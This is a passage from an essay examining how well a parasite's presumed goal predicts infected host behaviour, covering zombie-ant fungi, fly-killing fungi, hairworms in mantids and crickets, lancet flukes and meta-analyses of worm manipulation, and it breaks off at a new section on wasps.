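Araujo and Hughes describe infected ants as biting vegetation over foraging trails, where the spores can fall on healthy ants. This prediction does badly in the Thai forest. In *Graveyards on the Move*, Pontoppidan, Himaman and colleagues (2009) examined every leaf in the understory of 1,360 square metres of forest. They found 2,243 dead ants in dense patches they called graveyards, but only two live ants of the main host species. The healthy ants' trails seldom come down to the forest floor, and Pontoppidan and colleagues suggest that foraging ants avoid the graveyards.

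The fungus would meet more hosts in the canopy, but it can't grow there. In the formula, *H* may be high at 15 metres, but *G* is close to zero, and no number of passing ants can make up for that. When the two needs conflict, we can't predict from the goal alone which will prevail. We also need to know how well the fungus grows in each place. *Disease Dynamics in a Specialized Parasite of Ant Societies* (Andersen, Ferrari and colleagues, 2012) reports that other fungi often sterilise the parasite, so a graveyard is also somewhat less productive than it looks.

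The Brazilian ants nest at ground level and walk along twigs and branches on the forest floor, so the prediction is more likely to hold for them. Loreto and colleagues found corpses beside all 17 nests they examined. They mapped the ants' trails around four of the nests, along with 347 new corpses over six months. The number of deaths was not related to the number of trails. They searched only near nests, so the census can't show whether infected ants die closer to trails than expected by chance. An ant that collapsed soon after leaving the nest sick would also die near it.

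### Leaves and twigs

The assumed goal better explains a difference between forests. In an evergreen forest, a leaf can hold a corpse long enough for the fungus to mature, but in a temperate forest the leaf falls in autumn and takes the corpse to the ground. A fungus that wants its spores dispersed should therefore have its host bite something more permanent than a leaf there.

Penn State's *Climate change forced zombie ant fungi to adapt* (2018) describes how Raquel Loreto, David Hughes and colleagues compared infected ants using museum specimens, photographs and field records from around the world. Tropical ants bit leaves, while temperate ants bit twigs or bark, and 90% of the temperate ants had also wrapped their legs around the twig. In late summer the temperate ants have both leaves and twigs within reach, so availability doesn't explain the difference. A family tree of the fungi indicated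 that leaf-biting came first and that twig-biting evolved separately in North America and Japan.

Illness alone wouldn't lead us to expect this pattern, so it is some of the best evidence for attributing the goal to the fungus. But the researchers noticed the difference before they explained it, and *Gene expression during zombie ant biting behavior* (de Bekker, Ohm and colleagues, 2015) had already described it. The family tree was a further test, though it included only two separate origins. If the fungus lives in tropical forests that lose their leaves in the dry season, a real prediction would be that infected ants bite twigs there too.

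The contrast may also be less clear than it first appeared. *Metabarcoding reveals a hidden endophytic stage of the 'zombie-ant' fungus* (2026) reports infected ants dying on mosses, bromeliads and other surfaces in an evergreen Amazonian forest, and identifies a stage of the fungus that lives inside mosses. If that stage matters for the fungus's reproduction, biologists have been basing their predictions on an incomplete account of its life cycle.

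### The hour of death

Hughes and colleagues timed the bites of 16 infected ants in Thailand, and all 16 bit within a short period around noon. They had not predicted this, and the goal of dispersing spores doesn't obviously explain it, since the fungus would not release sexual spores for weeks. The timing was also different in other studies. In de Bekker and colleagues' laboratory, ants infected with a fungus from South Carolina were already biting when the observers first checked them, three hours after the lights came on. *Multiomic interpretation of fungus-infected ant metabolomes during manipulated summit disease* (2023) reports that Florida ants in the laboratory climbed and bit in the hours before dawn. The species may differ, or the artificial light and temperature may have shifted the timing.

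Dopp and de Bekker (2025), in *Insect circadian plasticity as a proposed target*, suggest that strong midday light helps the ants reach a spot where the fungus can grow for months. This might be true in Thailand, but it can't explain why the Florida ants bite before dawn, if they also do that in the wild. The time of spore release should matter more. Dopp and de Bekker report that the fungus releases its spores around dusk, when nocturnal ants set out to forage. That would suit the Brazilian host but not the Thai one, which stops foraging around sunset.

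The goal of dispersing spores gives a better reason for the fly fungus to kill at a particular hour, because this fungus needs humid air soon after its host dies. Death at dusk leaves the whole humid night for the spores to form. Elya, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanisms of parasite-induced summiting behavior in 'zombie' Drosophila*, kept infected fruit flies under 12 hours of light a day. On average the flies died 9 hours and 50 minutes after the lights came on, and 90% of deaths fell between hours 7 and 12. Most of the flies died in the afternoon or early evening of their artificial day, so "around sunset" is a loose description.

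Flies that starved or dried out died at no particular hour, so general weakness doesn't explain the timing. Infected flies still died at their usual time of day in constant darkness, which suggests an internal clock, though it is not clear whether the clock is the fly's or the fungus's. But earlier researchers had seen the evening deaths in house flies, so explaining the timing by the humid night doesn't count as predicting it.

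### Does the fungus make the fly climb?

Biologists call an infected insect's final climb summiting. Elya, Lok and colleagues (2018), in *Robust manipulation of the behavior of Drosophila melanogaster by a fungal pathogen*, wrote that infected fruit flies climb upward in the hours before death. But in many other cases nobody had watched the climb, and *The genus Entomophthora* (2021) points out that researchers often inferred it from finding dead flies on plants and fences.

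In 2023 Elya's group measured it. They put each fly in a narrow chamber 65 mm long, tilted at 30 degrees with food at the lower end, and tracked it until it died. Infected flies stayed near the food and hardly moved. About two and a half hours before death they began to walk much more, and their average speed rose from 0.18 to a peak of 0.87 mm per second. Their average height rose too. So far this looked like climbing, but changing the chamber gave a different picture:

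| Chamber | Where the flies went, on average, before death |
|---|---|
| Tilted, food at the bottom | Up, away from the food |
| Flat, food at one end | Away from the food, towards the middle |
| Tilted, food at the top | Down, away from the food |
| Longer, flat, food in the middle | No overall movement in either direction |
| Longer, tilted, food in the middle | Slightly up |

The burst of walking occurred whether or not the chamber sloped, and whether the food was at the top or the bottom. A fly at the closed end of a chamber can only move away from that end, so more walking takes it up from the bottom or down from the top. Only the longer tilted chamber showed that the flies also have some tendency to go up. The fungus makes the fly restless, and saying "it makes the fly climb" describes the usual result when the fly starts low down.

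The burst of walking seems to be specific to this infection. Flies dying of hunger or thirst didn't show it, and healthy flies given blood from summiting flies walked 37% further, in one ten-minute period, than those given blood from infected flies that weren't yet summiting. These results don't show that selection favoured the burst because it spreads spores. Testing that would require comparing how many new flies become infected when the dying fly walks more or less. Elya and colleagues suggest that a parasite may more easily evolve a way to make its host more active than a way to control the direction in which the host walks.

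Assuming the fungus aims to spread its spores still predicts where a fly will die reasonably well in ordinary surroundings. A fly that has been feeding near the ground will probably die higher up, so plants and fences are good places to look for dead flies. But "the fungus wants the fly to be high up, so it makes the fly climb" also includes a claim about how the fly behaves, which could be wrong even when the prediction about where it dies is right. That claim was wrong when the food was at the top, because a fly with a strong drive to climb would have stayed there.

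The fungus's goal of spreading its spores to new flies does not by itself predict that its host will die in a high place. Healthy flies also come to food, so someone who knew only the goal might have predicted that the host would die there. Biologists chose height as the means because they had already found dead flies in high places.

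## What does the goal miss when surroundings change or side effects appear?

A prediction based on a parasite's goal can come true even though the host is responding to something other than that goal, as with the restless flies that die high on plants. This matters when the surroundings change, because the host keeps responding to the same thing whether or not the parasite still benefits.

Some freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. The philosopher Larry Wright wrote in 1973 that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that experimenters can establish this with artificial lamps. He thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen varies with sunlight. Okasha agrees that a behaviour's goal and function can differ, but he corrects the biology. Light is the main cue the plankton respond to, but the benefit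 is probably safety from predators rather than oxygen.

Wright's "goal" is therefore the cue. Evolutionary biologists instead treat the benefit as the goal, and would say that the plankton want to avoid predators. A lamp over the water could change where the plankton swim without making them safer.

Wright also thought that a behaviour's function could be a later consequence of its goal. Okasha is less convinced, because if a behaviour's first result leads to a useful second one, both are useful, and which we call the function is partly a matter of convention. For a worm that mates in water, we could equally say it wants to reach water, to find a mate or to leave offspring. A cue such as light is different because it only has to occur in the same places or at the same times as the benefit, and need not be a step towards it. People can separate the two.

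Okasha gives the example of the *Portia* spider, which takes detours to reach its prey, even losing sight of it on the way, as if it had planned the route. Experiments show that the spider relies on a simple cue, deciding where to move at each moment by whether it sees horizontal lines. An obstacle course with misleading lines should therefore send it the wrong way, which we wouldn't predict if we assumed only that it wanted the prey.

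### A worm that needs lasting water

Hairworms, or nematomorphs, grow inside insects such as mantids and crickets. They dry out unless they emerge in water or waterlogged ground, as *Revealing the genetic mechanisms underpinning the parasite-induced water-seeking behaviour of insects* (2026) explains. The adults mate in the water, and their larvae infect young aquatic insects, which carry them back to land when the insects mature. A puddle that dries up before then kills the larvae. We would therefore predict that a hairworm will bring its host to water that lasts.

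A mantid can't wait to see how long a pool will last. Researchers at Kobe University had already found that infected mantids are drawn to horizontally polarized light, in which the waves vibrate mostly horizontally. Water surfaces reflect a lot of this light. In *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, Sawada, Sato and colleagues (2024) asked whether it also distinguishes lasting water from temporary water.

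They measured light reflected from 30 bodies of water in Japan where hairworms live. The reflected light was on average 38.1% polarized at perennial waters, which tend to be deep and dark, and 12.7% polarized at intermittent ones, which tend to be shallow and pale. The two types overlapped too much in brightness for it to be a useful guide. In a statistical model of these measurements, a body of water was more likely than not to be perennial if its polarization was above 23%.

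Sawada and colleagues gave infected mantids a choice between two polarized lights, and the mantids tended to go to the more strongly polarized one. The researchers then placed four pools in a greenhouse, with average polarizations of 2%, 23%, 43% and 61%. Infected mantids entered the 2% pool less often than the other three. The pools also ranged from 5 to 48 cm deep, so depth might have influenced this result, but it can't explain the choice between lights.

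The goal correctly predicted which kind of water the mantids would prefer, and illness alone would not explain a preference for strongly polarized light.

### The same mantids on a road

Asphalt is also smooth and dark. On roads near hairworm habitats, Sawada and colleagues found an average polarization of 30.2%. The range, 15.8% to 57%, overlaps heavily with that of perennial water. More than 80% of the mantids they collected from asphalt were infected, compared with fewer than 20% of those from trees. In Osaka they found over 100 dead worms along about 500 metres of road in 2021, and again in 2022.

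The difference between roads and trees could arise because infected mantids leave trees more often and turn up on any open ground, even if asphalt doesn't attract them. So Sawada and colleagues built four small mock roads in a greenhouse, one of asphalt with a polarization of 30.7% and three of differently coloured cement with polarizations from 2.8% to 18.6%. Infected mantids walked on the asphalt more often than on any of the cement. Asphalt differs from cement in other ways, so cement treated to polarize light more strongly would be a better comparison. But together with the choice between lights, the experiment makes polarization the most likely explanation.

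Ecologists call this an evolutionary trap. People change the surroundings, and a cue that used to lead to good outcomes now leads to bad ones. For a rough calculation, suppose that a mantid approaches any surface with a polarization above 23%, and that the measurements for each kind of surface follow a bell curve. The mantid would then approach about 93% of perennial waters, 19% of intermittent ones and 75% of asphalt surfaces. If it met equal numbers of the two kinds of water and no roads, about five out of six surfaces it approached would be perennial water. If it met equal numbers of all three surfaces, only about half would be, even though neither the worm nor the mantid had changed.

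We can compare what the goal and the cue predict for surfaces that a mantid's ancestors never met, alongside two familiar ones:

| Surface | If the worm "wants lasting water" | If the mantid approaches strongly polarized light |
|---|---|---|
| Deep, dark pool | Enter | Enter |
| Shallow, pale puddle | Stay away | Stay away |
| Asphalt road | Stay away | Approach |
| Sheet of glossy black plastic | Stay away | Approach |
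| Deep pool with a pale lining | Enter | Mostly ignore |

We could not tell which description is better by observing mantids only at natural pools and puddles. On asphalt, only the cue predicts their behavior correctly. (An AI system trained to collect a coin in a video game went wrong in a similar way when researchers moved the coin.) The plastic sheet and the pale-lined pool would be useful further tests, especially the pool, because there the cue predicts that the host will miss water the worm needs.

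Wanting water gives us no reason to expect the worm, or the mantid, to mistake a road for water, and Dennett's method starts by attributing true beliefs. Someone using the intentional stance could correct the prediction by adding this mistaken belief, but they would know to add it only after learning about polarized light. By then, we could predict the mantid's behaviour without mentioning a belief.

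The goal is still useful for finding the cue. Researchers can look for features that a mantid can detect and that distinguished lasting water from other surfaces in the worm's past surroundings, then measure those features on a new surface before any mantid reaches it. Sawada and colleagues tested the explanation after people had already seen infected mantids on roads, so they did not predict the deaths there.

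The deaths also don't show that attributing the goal was wrong, because the attribution is about past selection. Selection might now favour worms whose hosts avoid roads, but Sawada and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the deaths are reducing the worms' numbers or changing how they evolve.

### Crickets that enter water without looking for it

Even without a road nearby, "the worm wants water" can lead a reader to expect that an infected host will seek out water from a distance. Coates, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Dehydration does not drive host behavioural manipulation by hairworms*, put house crickets in a Y-shaped maze with a trough of water in one arm. Infected crickets, starting a metre away, chose the arm with water no more often than expected by chance. But once they reached the trough, they were more likely than uninfected crickets to interact with the water, and every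 infected cricket that did so went right in.

The maze may have lacked a cue that crickets use outdoors, such as polarized light, though Coates and colleagues suggest that polarized light may matter more for mantids, which live in trees above the water, than for crickets on the ground. They also discuss a two-step explanation, in which an infected cricket first moves erratically, which makes it more likely to come across water, and then enters any water it meets. If this explanation is right, an infected cricket far from a stream should wander in no particular direction, even though heading straight for the water would benefit its worm.

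The experiment also tested whether hairworms work by making their hosts thirsty. Uninfected crickets deprived of water were more likely than other uninfected crickets to hold their heads under the surface for more than five seconds, but no more likely to climb in. In the crickets' blood, infection changed the levels of 27 proteins and dehydration changed 17, with no overlap. A cricket can drink without climbing in, but a hairworm needs to get out of its host and into the water, so here the worm's goal predicts the behaviour at the water's edge better than the cricket's own needs do.

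### Ants that let go in the heat

Ants infected with lancet fluke respond to temperature, which is a cue but can also be a danger. The University of Copenhagen's project description *Host behavior modification by parasites* explains the ants' timing by its benefit, which is that they latch on mainly when grazing mammals are feeding. Deer, for example, are most active around dawn and dusk. If the fluke's goal is to reach a grazer alive, we would expect the ant to latch on early and late in the day and let go around midday.

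This holds on warm days. In a Danish forest, Gasque and Fredensborg observed 1,264 clamped ants over 13 days and usually found the most in the early morning and the late afternoon or evening. But time of day had no significant effect once they took temperature into account. The odds that an ant was clamped on fell by about a tenth with each additional degree Celsius, so a ten-degree rise would cut them to about a third. Marked ants also switched between clamping on and letting go more often on days when the temperature varied more.

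The two explanations differ more at night and on cool days. Of 30 marked ants that were clamped on one evening, 29 were still clamped in the same place the next morning. In late September and October, up to a third of the ants stayed clamped on throughout a day's observations. Both findings contradict the prediction that ants would be up only during the grazers' busiest hours. It is reasonable to reply that staying up does an ant little harm when it is cool, and that a deer might come by at any hour, but this defense of the goal relies on knowing how temperature affects the ant as well as what the fluke needs.

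In a hot spell, the ants should clamp on later in the evening and let go earlier in the morning. If it were still hot at dusk, many would be on the ground while deer were feeding. In a cold spell, many should stay clamped on day and night, within reach of any passing grazer but unable to forage. But temperature alone explained only about a quarter of the variation in how many ants were clamped on, and a model that also included other factors, such as the date, explained about half.

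The ant's response to temperature may benefit the fluke in two ways. Letting go in the heat protects the ant at any time of day. Clamping on when it is cool brings the ant to grazers only if they feed at those hours, which a farmer could easily change by letting sheep out only in the midday heat. Someone reasoning from the fluke's goal would then predict that the ants should be up at noon, but if they follow temperature they would be down.

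Even the usual match between cool hours and grazing is partly an assumption, because Gasque and Fredensborg took the grazers' habits from other studies. We also shouldn't expect temperature to be the cue for other parasites. Higher temperatures had no effect on how a thorny-headed worm manipulates the gammarids it infects. Gasque and Fredensborg suggest that light matters more for this worm because it determines whether the gammarid meets the worm's next host.

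A warming climate could disrupt such timing in other parasites. Labaude, Rigaud and Cézilly (2015), in *Host manipulation in the face of environmental changes*, note that an intermediate host and a final host may share a habitat for only a short part of the year. Selection should then have favored parasites that manipulate their host during that period. If warming changes when the parasite matures or where the two hosts live, the manipulation may peak at the wrong time. Some worms also make fish prefer warmer water, which separates infected fish from healthy ones. If all the water warmed to the temperature infected fish prefer, the two groups would no longer be separated.

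### Crickets as food for trout

A goal attribution can also be right about what a parasite gains but leave out its largest effects on other animals. *Nematomorph parasites drive energy flow through a riparian ecosystem* (Sato, Watanabe and colleagues, 2011) reports that camel crickets and grasshoppers were 20 times more likely to enter a Japanese mountain stream if they carried a hairworm. Endangered trout ate the infected insects, which supplied 60% of the trout population's energy intake over the year. The trout grew fastest in autumn, when the worms were driving the insects into the stream.

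Trout are dead-end predators for hairworms, so a worm gains nothing when a trout eats its cricket, and it can die if it is swallowed too. Sato (2011), in *Adult hairworms face the risk of ingestion by stream salmonids*, found that 18 of 187 trout had swallowed adult worms along with crickets. The worm's goal would have let us predict that infected crickets would enter streams, but not that they would become the main food of a fish population.

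One reason is that the effect depends on how common infection is. If a fraction *i* of the crickets near a stream is infected, and infection makes a cricket 20 times more likely to enter the water, then the infected share of the crickets that enter is

20*i* / (20*i* + 1 − *i*).

If 1% of crickets were infected, about a sixth of those entering the stream would carry worms. That share would rise to about 70% if 10% were infected, and to about 95% if half were. The worm's goal and its effect on each cricket are the same in all three cases.

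The 60% figure comes from one stream, and the trout's diet varies a great deal. In *A nematomorph parasite explains variation in terrestrial subsidies to trout streams*, Sato, Watanabe and colleagues (2011) compared nine streams, where crickets and their relatives made up 46% of the trout's stomach contents on average, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Trout ate more of these insects, relative to their own mass, in streams with more hairworms, but the amount was not related to the number of camel crickets nearby. Streams in conifer plantations had fewer hairworms than those in natural deciduous forest, so a forecast of how much food the trout will get also has to account for forestry.

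When trout get this food depends on which hairworms are present. Asakura, Futamura and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverse host-parasite interactions mediate seasonal ecosystem linkages* that, in Hokkaido streams, one group of hairworms brought ground beetles into the water in spring, while another brought crickets and their relatives in autumn. All these worms need water, so we can't predict from their shared goal when trout will be fed. If one group disappeared, the trout would lose that season's supply.

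The crickets may also supply EPA, an omega-3 fatty acid that fish need. *Nematomorph parasites potentially drive nutritional flow from terrestrial to aquatic ecosystems* (2026) reports that a camel cricket contains about 0.17 mg of EPA. That is roughly 4 to 17 times as much as the aquatic invertebrates in the comparison contained, mainly because a cricket is much larger. Infection did not significantly change the proportion of EPA in the crickets' fat.

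Further effects depend on what trout do when they have more food. *Nematomorph parasites indirectly alter the food web and ecosystem function of streams* (Sato, Egusa and colleagues, 2012) describes a field experiment in which fish ate fewer invertebrates from the stream bed when crickets were available. Algae on the stream bed then decreased, and dead leaves broke down slightly faster. To predict this, we would need to know that the fish switch to crickets and that the invertebrates they leave alone feed on algae and leaves. If the extra food eventually allowed more trout to survive, the larger population might eat more invertebrates, which could reverse the effect.

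### The same goal with opposite effects

Even the direction of an effect can depend on details that the parasite's goal leaves out. *Parasite transmission between trophic levels stabilizes predator–prey interaction* (Rogawa, Ogata and Mougi, 2018) models a parasite that makes infected prey easier for its final host, a predator, to catch. In the model, strong manipulation kept predator and prey numbers steady when infected predators could breed, but made the numbers unstable when infected predators could not.

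Predators that catch more prey normally have more young, which soon bring the number of prey back down. If eating infected prey leaves a predator sterile, the additional food doesn't produce more predators, so this check is delayed and prey numbers can rise for longer. Rogawa and colleagues found that even a very low birth rate among infected predators could let manipulation steady the populations. Whether infected predators are sterile or still breed a little, the parasite has the same goal and manipulation makes its host easier to catch. These results come from a model, and the researchers call for systematic comparisons of how well infected and uninfected hosts breed.

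The same parasite may also affect different hosts differently. In French rivers, the thorny-headed worm *Pomphorhynchus laevis* infects both a native gammarid, *Gammarus pulex*, and an invading one, *Gammarus roeseli*. Infection reverses the native's response to light but leaves the invader's unchanged. Labaude and colleagues think this probably helps the invader, because only the native becomes easier for fish to catch when infected. The worm would benefit if a fish ate either host, so we could not have predicted from its goal which gammarid it would help.

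## How often do the predictions hold across many species?

Most of the evidence so far comes from a few well-studied parasites, and researchers may have chosen some of them because they change their hosts so strongly. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can show whether the predictions hold more widely. Nina Hafer-Hahmann (the Hafer of the copepod experiments) collected 1,635 observations from 207 studies for *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, published in February 2026. The observations cover 82 kinds of parasitic worm and 80 kinds of host. They include only worms that reach their next host by being eaten, so the results aren't evidence about fungi, hairworms or *Toxoplasma*.

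### How the studies were scored

Each study had to compare infected hosts with uninfected ones and identify the worm's stage. Hafer-Hahmann converted each result to Cohen's *d*, as Poulin had done, but kept its sign, which was positive if infected hosts seemed easier for a predator to catch and negative if they seemed harder. If the worms behave as if they had the goal, the values should be positive for infective worms and negative for younger ones.

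Small studies give less certain results. With *n*₁ uninfected and *n*₂ infected hosts, the standard error of *d* is

√[(*n*₁ + *n*₂)/(*n*₁*n*₂) + *d*²/(2(*n*₁ + *n*₂))].

For a *d* of 0.72, the standard error is 0.33 with 20 hosts in each group and 0.10 with 200. Hafer-Hahmann's statistical model gave more weight to precise results and allowed for similarities between results from the same study or from related species. Hafer-Hahmann judged whether a factor such as the worm's stage mattered by testing whether including it helped the model predict observations left out of the fitting. An improvement counted as clear if it was more than twice its standard error.

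Researchers disagree about how to tell manipulation from side effects, so Hafer-Hahmann included any change that could plausibly help transmission by altering the host's risk of being eaten. A worm that merely weakened its host could therefore score as highly as one that had evolved to expose its host to predators. The averages show how well the goal predicts what happens to infected hosts, but not how often selection favoured the change.

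| Observations | What the goal predicts | Average *d* (95% interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infective worms | Above zero | 0.72 (0.35 to 1.09) | 196 |
| Worms not yet infective | Below zero | 0.08 (−0.32 to 0.44) | 49 |
| Worms changing stage | In between | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.70) | 16 |
| Worms of both stages in one host | Unclear | 0.74 (0.36 to 1.12) | 11 |
| Correct predator present | Above zero | 0.63 (0.25 to 0.99) | 78 |
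| Dead-end predator present | Zero or below | 0.47 (0.04 to 0.87) | 20 |
| No predator present | Depends on the behaviour | 0.29 (−0.08 to 0.66) | 181 |

The last three rows average over worms of all stages, so they understate the effect of infective worms alone. The "correct predator" row also includes tests that used only a general sign of danger.

### Exposure without clear protection

On average, infective worms expose their hosts to predators, as predicted. If the measurements for infected and uninfected hosts follow bell curves of the same width, a *d* of 0.72 means that in a random pair of one infected and one uninfected host, the infected one would seem easier to catch about 69% of the time. In 65 direct measurements of predation from 32 papers, the average *d* was 1.04 (0.31 to 1.82), so the behavioural measures don't seem to overstate the danger.

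When Hafer-Hahmann separated the types of behaviour, impairment showed the largest effects, though the differences between types were not clear. Poulin and Maure (2015), in *Host Manipulation by Parasites*, call a predation test the "acid test" of adaptive manipulation, and complain that researchers had run one for only 26 of the 138 host-parasite combinations studied. More tests would help, but a host weakened by illness could also pass this test.

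Early protection would be better evidence of a goal, but the prediction fails as a general rule. The average for worms that are not yet infective is close to zero, and its interval is compatible with slight protection but not with protection as strong as the later exposure. The direct evidence is much more limited, with only eight measurements of predation from six papers. Their average is −0.13, with an interval from −0.82 to 0.59, which is compatible with strong protection or considerable exposure. These averages don't support the timing model's suggestion that protection should evolve more easily than exposure.

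The combination of host and parasite accounted for 19.3% of the variation in results for young worms, compared with 1.5% for infective ones. This suggests that some young worms protect their hosts and others do not, even though the average effect is near zero. We would expect this pattern if the copepod tapeworm does protect its host but is not typical.

Thorny-headed worms may be another exception. *Magnitude and direction of parasite-induced phenotypic alterations* (Fayard, Dechaume-Moncharmont and colleagues, 2020) pooled 279 estimates from 81 studies of these worms. Infective worms changed their hosts moderately in the direction that favours transmission. Younger worms tended to have the opposite effect, of about the same size, although there were few estimates for them. Some of the largest changes were in reproduction and immunity. Hafer-Hahmann left these out, and they could easily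 be side effects.

The analysis by Fayard and colleagues covered only 13 of the almost 1,300 species of thorny-headed worms reported in *Hooking the scientific community on thorny-headed worms* (Perrot-Minnot, Cozzarolo and colleagues, 2023). The two meta-analyses are also not independent, because Hafer-Hahmann added the earlier data to the new collection. The weaker overall result for young worms therefore probably comes mostly from other groups, such as tapeworms, flukes and roundworms.

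In hosts carrying worms of both stages, the average was almost the same as for infective worms alone. This again counts against the theory that the younger worm, with more to lose, should prevail. It is weaker evidence that infective worms actively override younger ones, because adding a young worm should make no difference if young worms usually do nothing. Hafer-Hahmann replies that infective worms prevailed even in experiments where the younger ones were normally the stronger manipulators. That evidence comes from individual experiments, and the pooled average adds little to it.

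### The right predator and the wrong one

Infected hosts differed more from uninfected ones when the correct predator was present than when there was no predator. Hafer-Hahmann suggests that this may keep the parasite from using resources to alter its host's behaviour when transmission is unlikely. But uninfected animals change their behaviour when they detect a predator. If infected animals do not, the difference between the two groups grows even though neither the worm nor its host has responded to the predator.

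Results for young worms fit the second explanation better. A young worm that adjusted its effect to the danger should have protected its host most when the correct predator was present, since being eaten would kill the worm. Instead, young worms' effect also shifted towards exposing the host when that predator was present, and their average effect never differed clearly from zero.

The result for dead-end predators contradicts the strict version of the steering prediction. The average was lower than for the correct predator, as the looser version predicts, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. Only 79 observations, on 13 combinations of host and parasite, involved dead-end predators. Even if exposure to predators benefits many parasites overall, assuming that a worm wants to reach a duck is apparently a poor guide to how its host will behave near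 a fish.

### Parasites that do not need a predator

One way to separate effects that serve a parasite's goals from effects of illness is to compare parasites that need their host to be eaten with parasites that do not. Hasik, de Angeli Dutra and colleagues (*Resetting our expectations for parasites and their effects on species interactions*, 2022) pooled 154 studies of how infected and uninfected organisms fared against predators, competitors and plant-eaters. They gave negative scores to effects that were bad for the host. Parasites that need their host to be eaten made predation worse, with an average score of −0.80 (−1.56 to −0.05). Parasitoids, whose young grow inside a host and kill it when they emerge, tended to make predation less likely, but this effect was not statistically significant.

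A parasitoid dies if a predator eats its host too early, so the contrast is in the predicted direction. The contrast would be hard to explain if every serious infection made an animal easier to catch. The evidence is only suggestive, because the overall test of whether effects on different interactions depended on the kind of parasite was not significant (*P* = 0.11). Predators may also avoid prey containing parasitoids because it is poor food, which would protect the parasitoid without any manipulation.

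This seems to conflict with Poulin's earlier finding that the parasites with nothing to gain changed their hosts most. Both findings could be true if those parasites cause large changes in no consistent direction. Such changes would add up in an analysis that ignores direction but partly cancel out in one that accounts for it.

Hasik and colleagues also tested whether infected hosts vary less than uninfected ones in how they fare against predators, as they should if a parasite makes every host behave in the way that suits it. They divided each group's standard deviation by its mean, then took the logarithm of the ratio of the infected group's figure to the uninfected group's. A negative value means less variation among infected hosts. They found no significant reduction in variation for parasites that need their host to be eaten.

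This prediction failed, but it followed only loosely from the goal. Selection favours worms that raise the chance of reaching the next host, and they may do this without making their hosts alike. Hosts also carry different numbers of worms, which should make them vary more. Hasik and colleagues compared only infected with uninfected hosts, because studies rarely reported how effects changed with the number of parasites.

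Hafer-Hahmann looked for another sign of adaptation in the worms' family tree. Relatedness among the parasites explained only 0.6% of the variation in the effects of infective worms. This fits the idea that manipulation evolved many times, which is one of Poulin's criteria for an adaptation. However, relatedness would also explain little of the variation if most infections weakened their hosts to a similar degree.

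### What selective publication does to the averages

If researchers publish all their results, small studies should vary more than large ones but have about the same average. In Hafer-Hahmann's data, the average *d* rose by 1.45 for each unit of standard error (1.11 to 1.80). At that rate, the effect would be about 0.3 larger in a study with 20 hosts in each group than in one with 200. For young worms, the slope was in the opposite direction, with less precise studies showing more protection. In both cases, less precise studies had results further in the predicted direction, as we would expect if disappointing results often stay unpublished.

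Part of the slope could have causes other than publication bias. The formula for the standard error includes *d*, so larger effects automatically have larger standard errors. Researchers may also use fewer animals when they expect a dramatic effect. Even so, Hafer-Hahmann considered the evidence of publication bias strong and included the standard error in every model to account for it.

That adjustment may not remove all the exaggeration, because averages from such models normally describe a study of typical precision. If the typical standard error were 0.3, for example, extending the slope to a perfectly precise study would reduce the average for infective worms from 0.72 to about 0.28. Such extrapolations can overcorrect, but this illustration suggests that the true effect could be much smaller than the published average. For young worms, the correction would move the average further from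 protection, so selective publication can't explain why that prediction failed.

Hasik and colleagues found no sign of publication bias, but their collection covered many kinds of parasite and interaction, with no single expected direction of effect. About 99% of the variation in their results reflected real differences between effects rather than sampling error. That much variation would make a bias in one group of studies hard to detect.

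The decline in reported effects that Poulin found in 2000 also appeared in his 14 estimates of increased predation (rank correlation with publication year of −0.55). Because all 14 were statistically significant, a growing willingness to publish null results can't explain that trend. Poulin thought the most likely reason was the early focus on thorny-headed worms. Hafer-Hahmann found no overall decline in the larger collection, and neither did other recent meta-analyses. In the results for young worms, though, *d* fell by about 0.03 a year, so newer studies reported more protection. This trend could be due to better experiments, or to researchers increasingly looking for protection and publishing when they found it.

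### Animals infected in the wild

Many studies use animals that were already infected when researchers caught them. Poulin and Maure point out that in such cases the unusual behaviour may have come before the infection and made it more likely. A bold fish, for example, might swallow more infected prey. Poulin and Maure also report that the share of studies using experimental infections fell from about half in the 1990s to less than a tenth in the early 2010s.

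In Hafer-Hahmann's analysis, infective worms had an average effect of 0.85 in naturally infected hosts and 0.47 in experimentally infected ones. Including the method of infection did not clearly improve the model's predictions, so the difference is uncertain. If it is real, more than two fifths of the effect in wild-caught animals might not be caused by the worm. Laboratory infections could also be milder than natural ones. The interval for experimental infections, 0.20 to 0.74, is entirely above zero, so the main prediction holds in this stricter test, though the effect is smaller.

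### Failed predictions and poor measures

Theory also predicts that infective worms should manipulate their hosts most where suitable predators are rare or hosts die young, and that younger worms should do so most where predators are common. Hafer-Hahmann tested these ideas using the host's size, lifespan and position in the food web, and features such as habitat and the type of next host. None had a clear effect. Worms that pass to birds seemed to manipulate most strongly and those that pass to land vertebrates least, but including the type of next host in the analysis gave no clear improvement, and even less without the outliers.

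These results count against the theory only if the measures were good enough to detect the effect. The body size of a fish species says little about how many herons hunt at a particular lake, and the worms there would have evolved under local conditions. Random error in a measure also flattens any relationship with it:

measured slope = true slope × *V*/(*V* + *E*),

where *V* is the variation in real predation risk and *E* is the variation due to error. If error makes up four fifths of the total, the measured slope is only a fifth of the true one, and could easily disappear among differences between studies. Hafer-Hahmann mentions one earlier study that used a local measure. Across several populations of gammarids, a thorny-headed worm tended to manipulate its hosts less where there were more fish. This is what the theory predicts, though it was only a tendency in one kind of worm.

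Poor measurement is a less convincing explanation for the failed predictions about early protection and dead-end predators. Researchers can identify a worm's stage and a predator's species with little error, so errors in measuring the predictor can't explain those failures. The measurement of risk is more open to doubt, especially for young worms, because most studies recorded the host's behaviour and assumed how it affected the risk of being eaten. Direct predation tests on hosts with young worms, using both suitable and dead-end predators, would show whether the predictions failed because the assumed goal was wrong or because behaviour was a poor measure of risk.

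## When does talk of wanting mislead?

Talk of what a parasite wants can mislead people even when it correctly predicts what an infected host will do. It encourages three separate errors:

- People see that a parasite benefits from a change in its host, and conclude that selection favoured the change.
- They accept that selection favoured the change, and conclude that the parasite has a special means of controlling the host, such as a chemical that acts on its brain.
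- They hear a vivid story so often that they treat it as established.

A parasite of wasps shows how easily people make the first two errors, and how researchers can avoid them.

### Wasps that desert their nests

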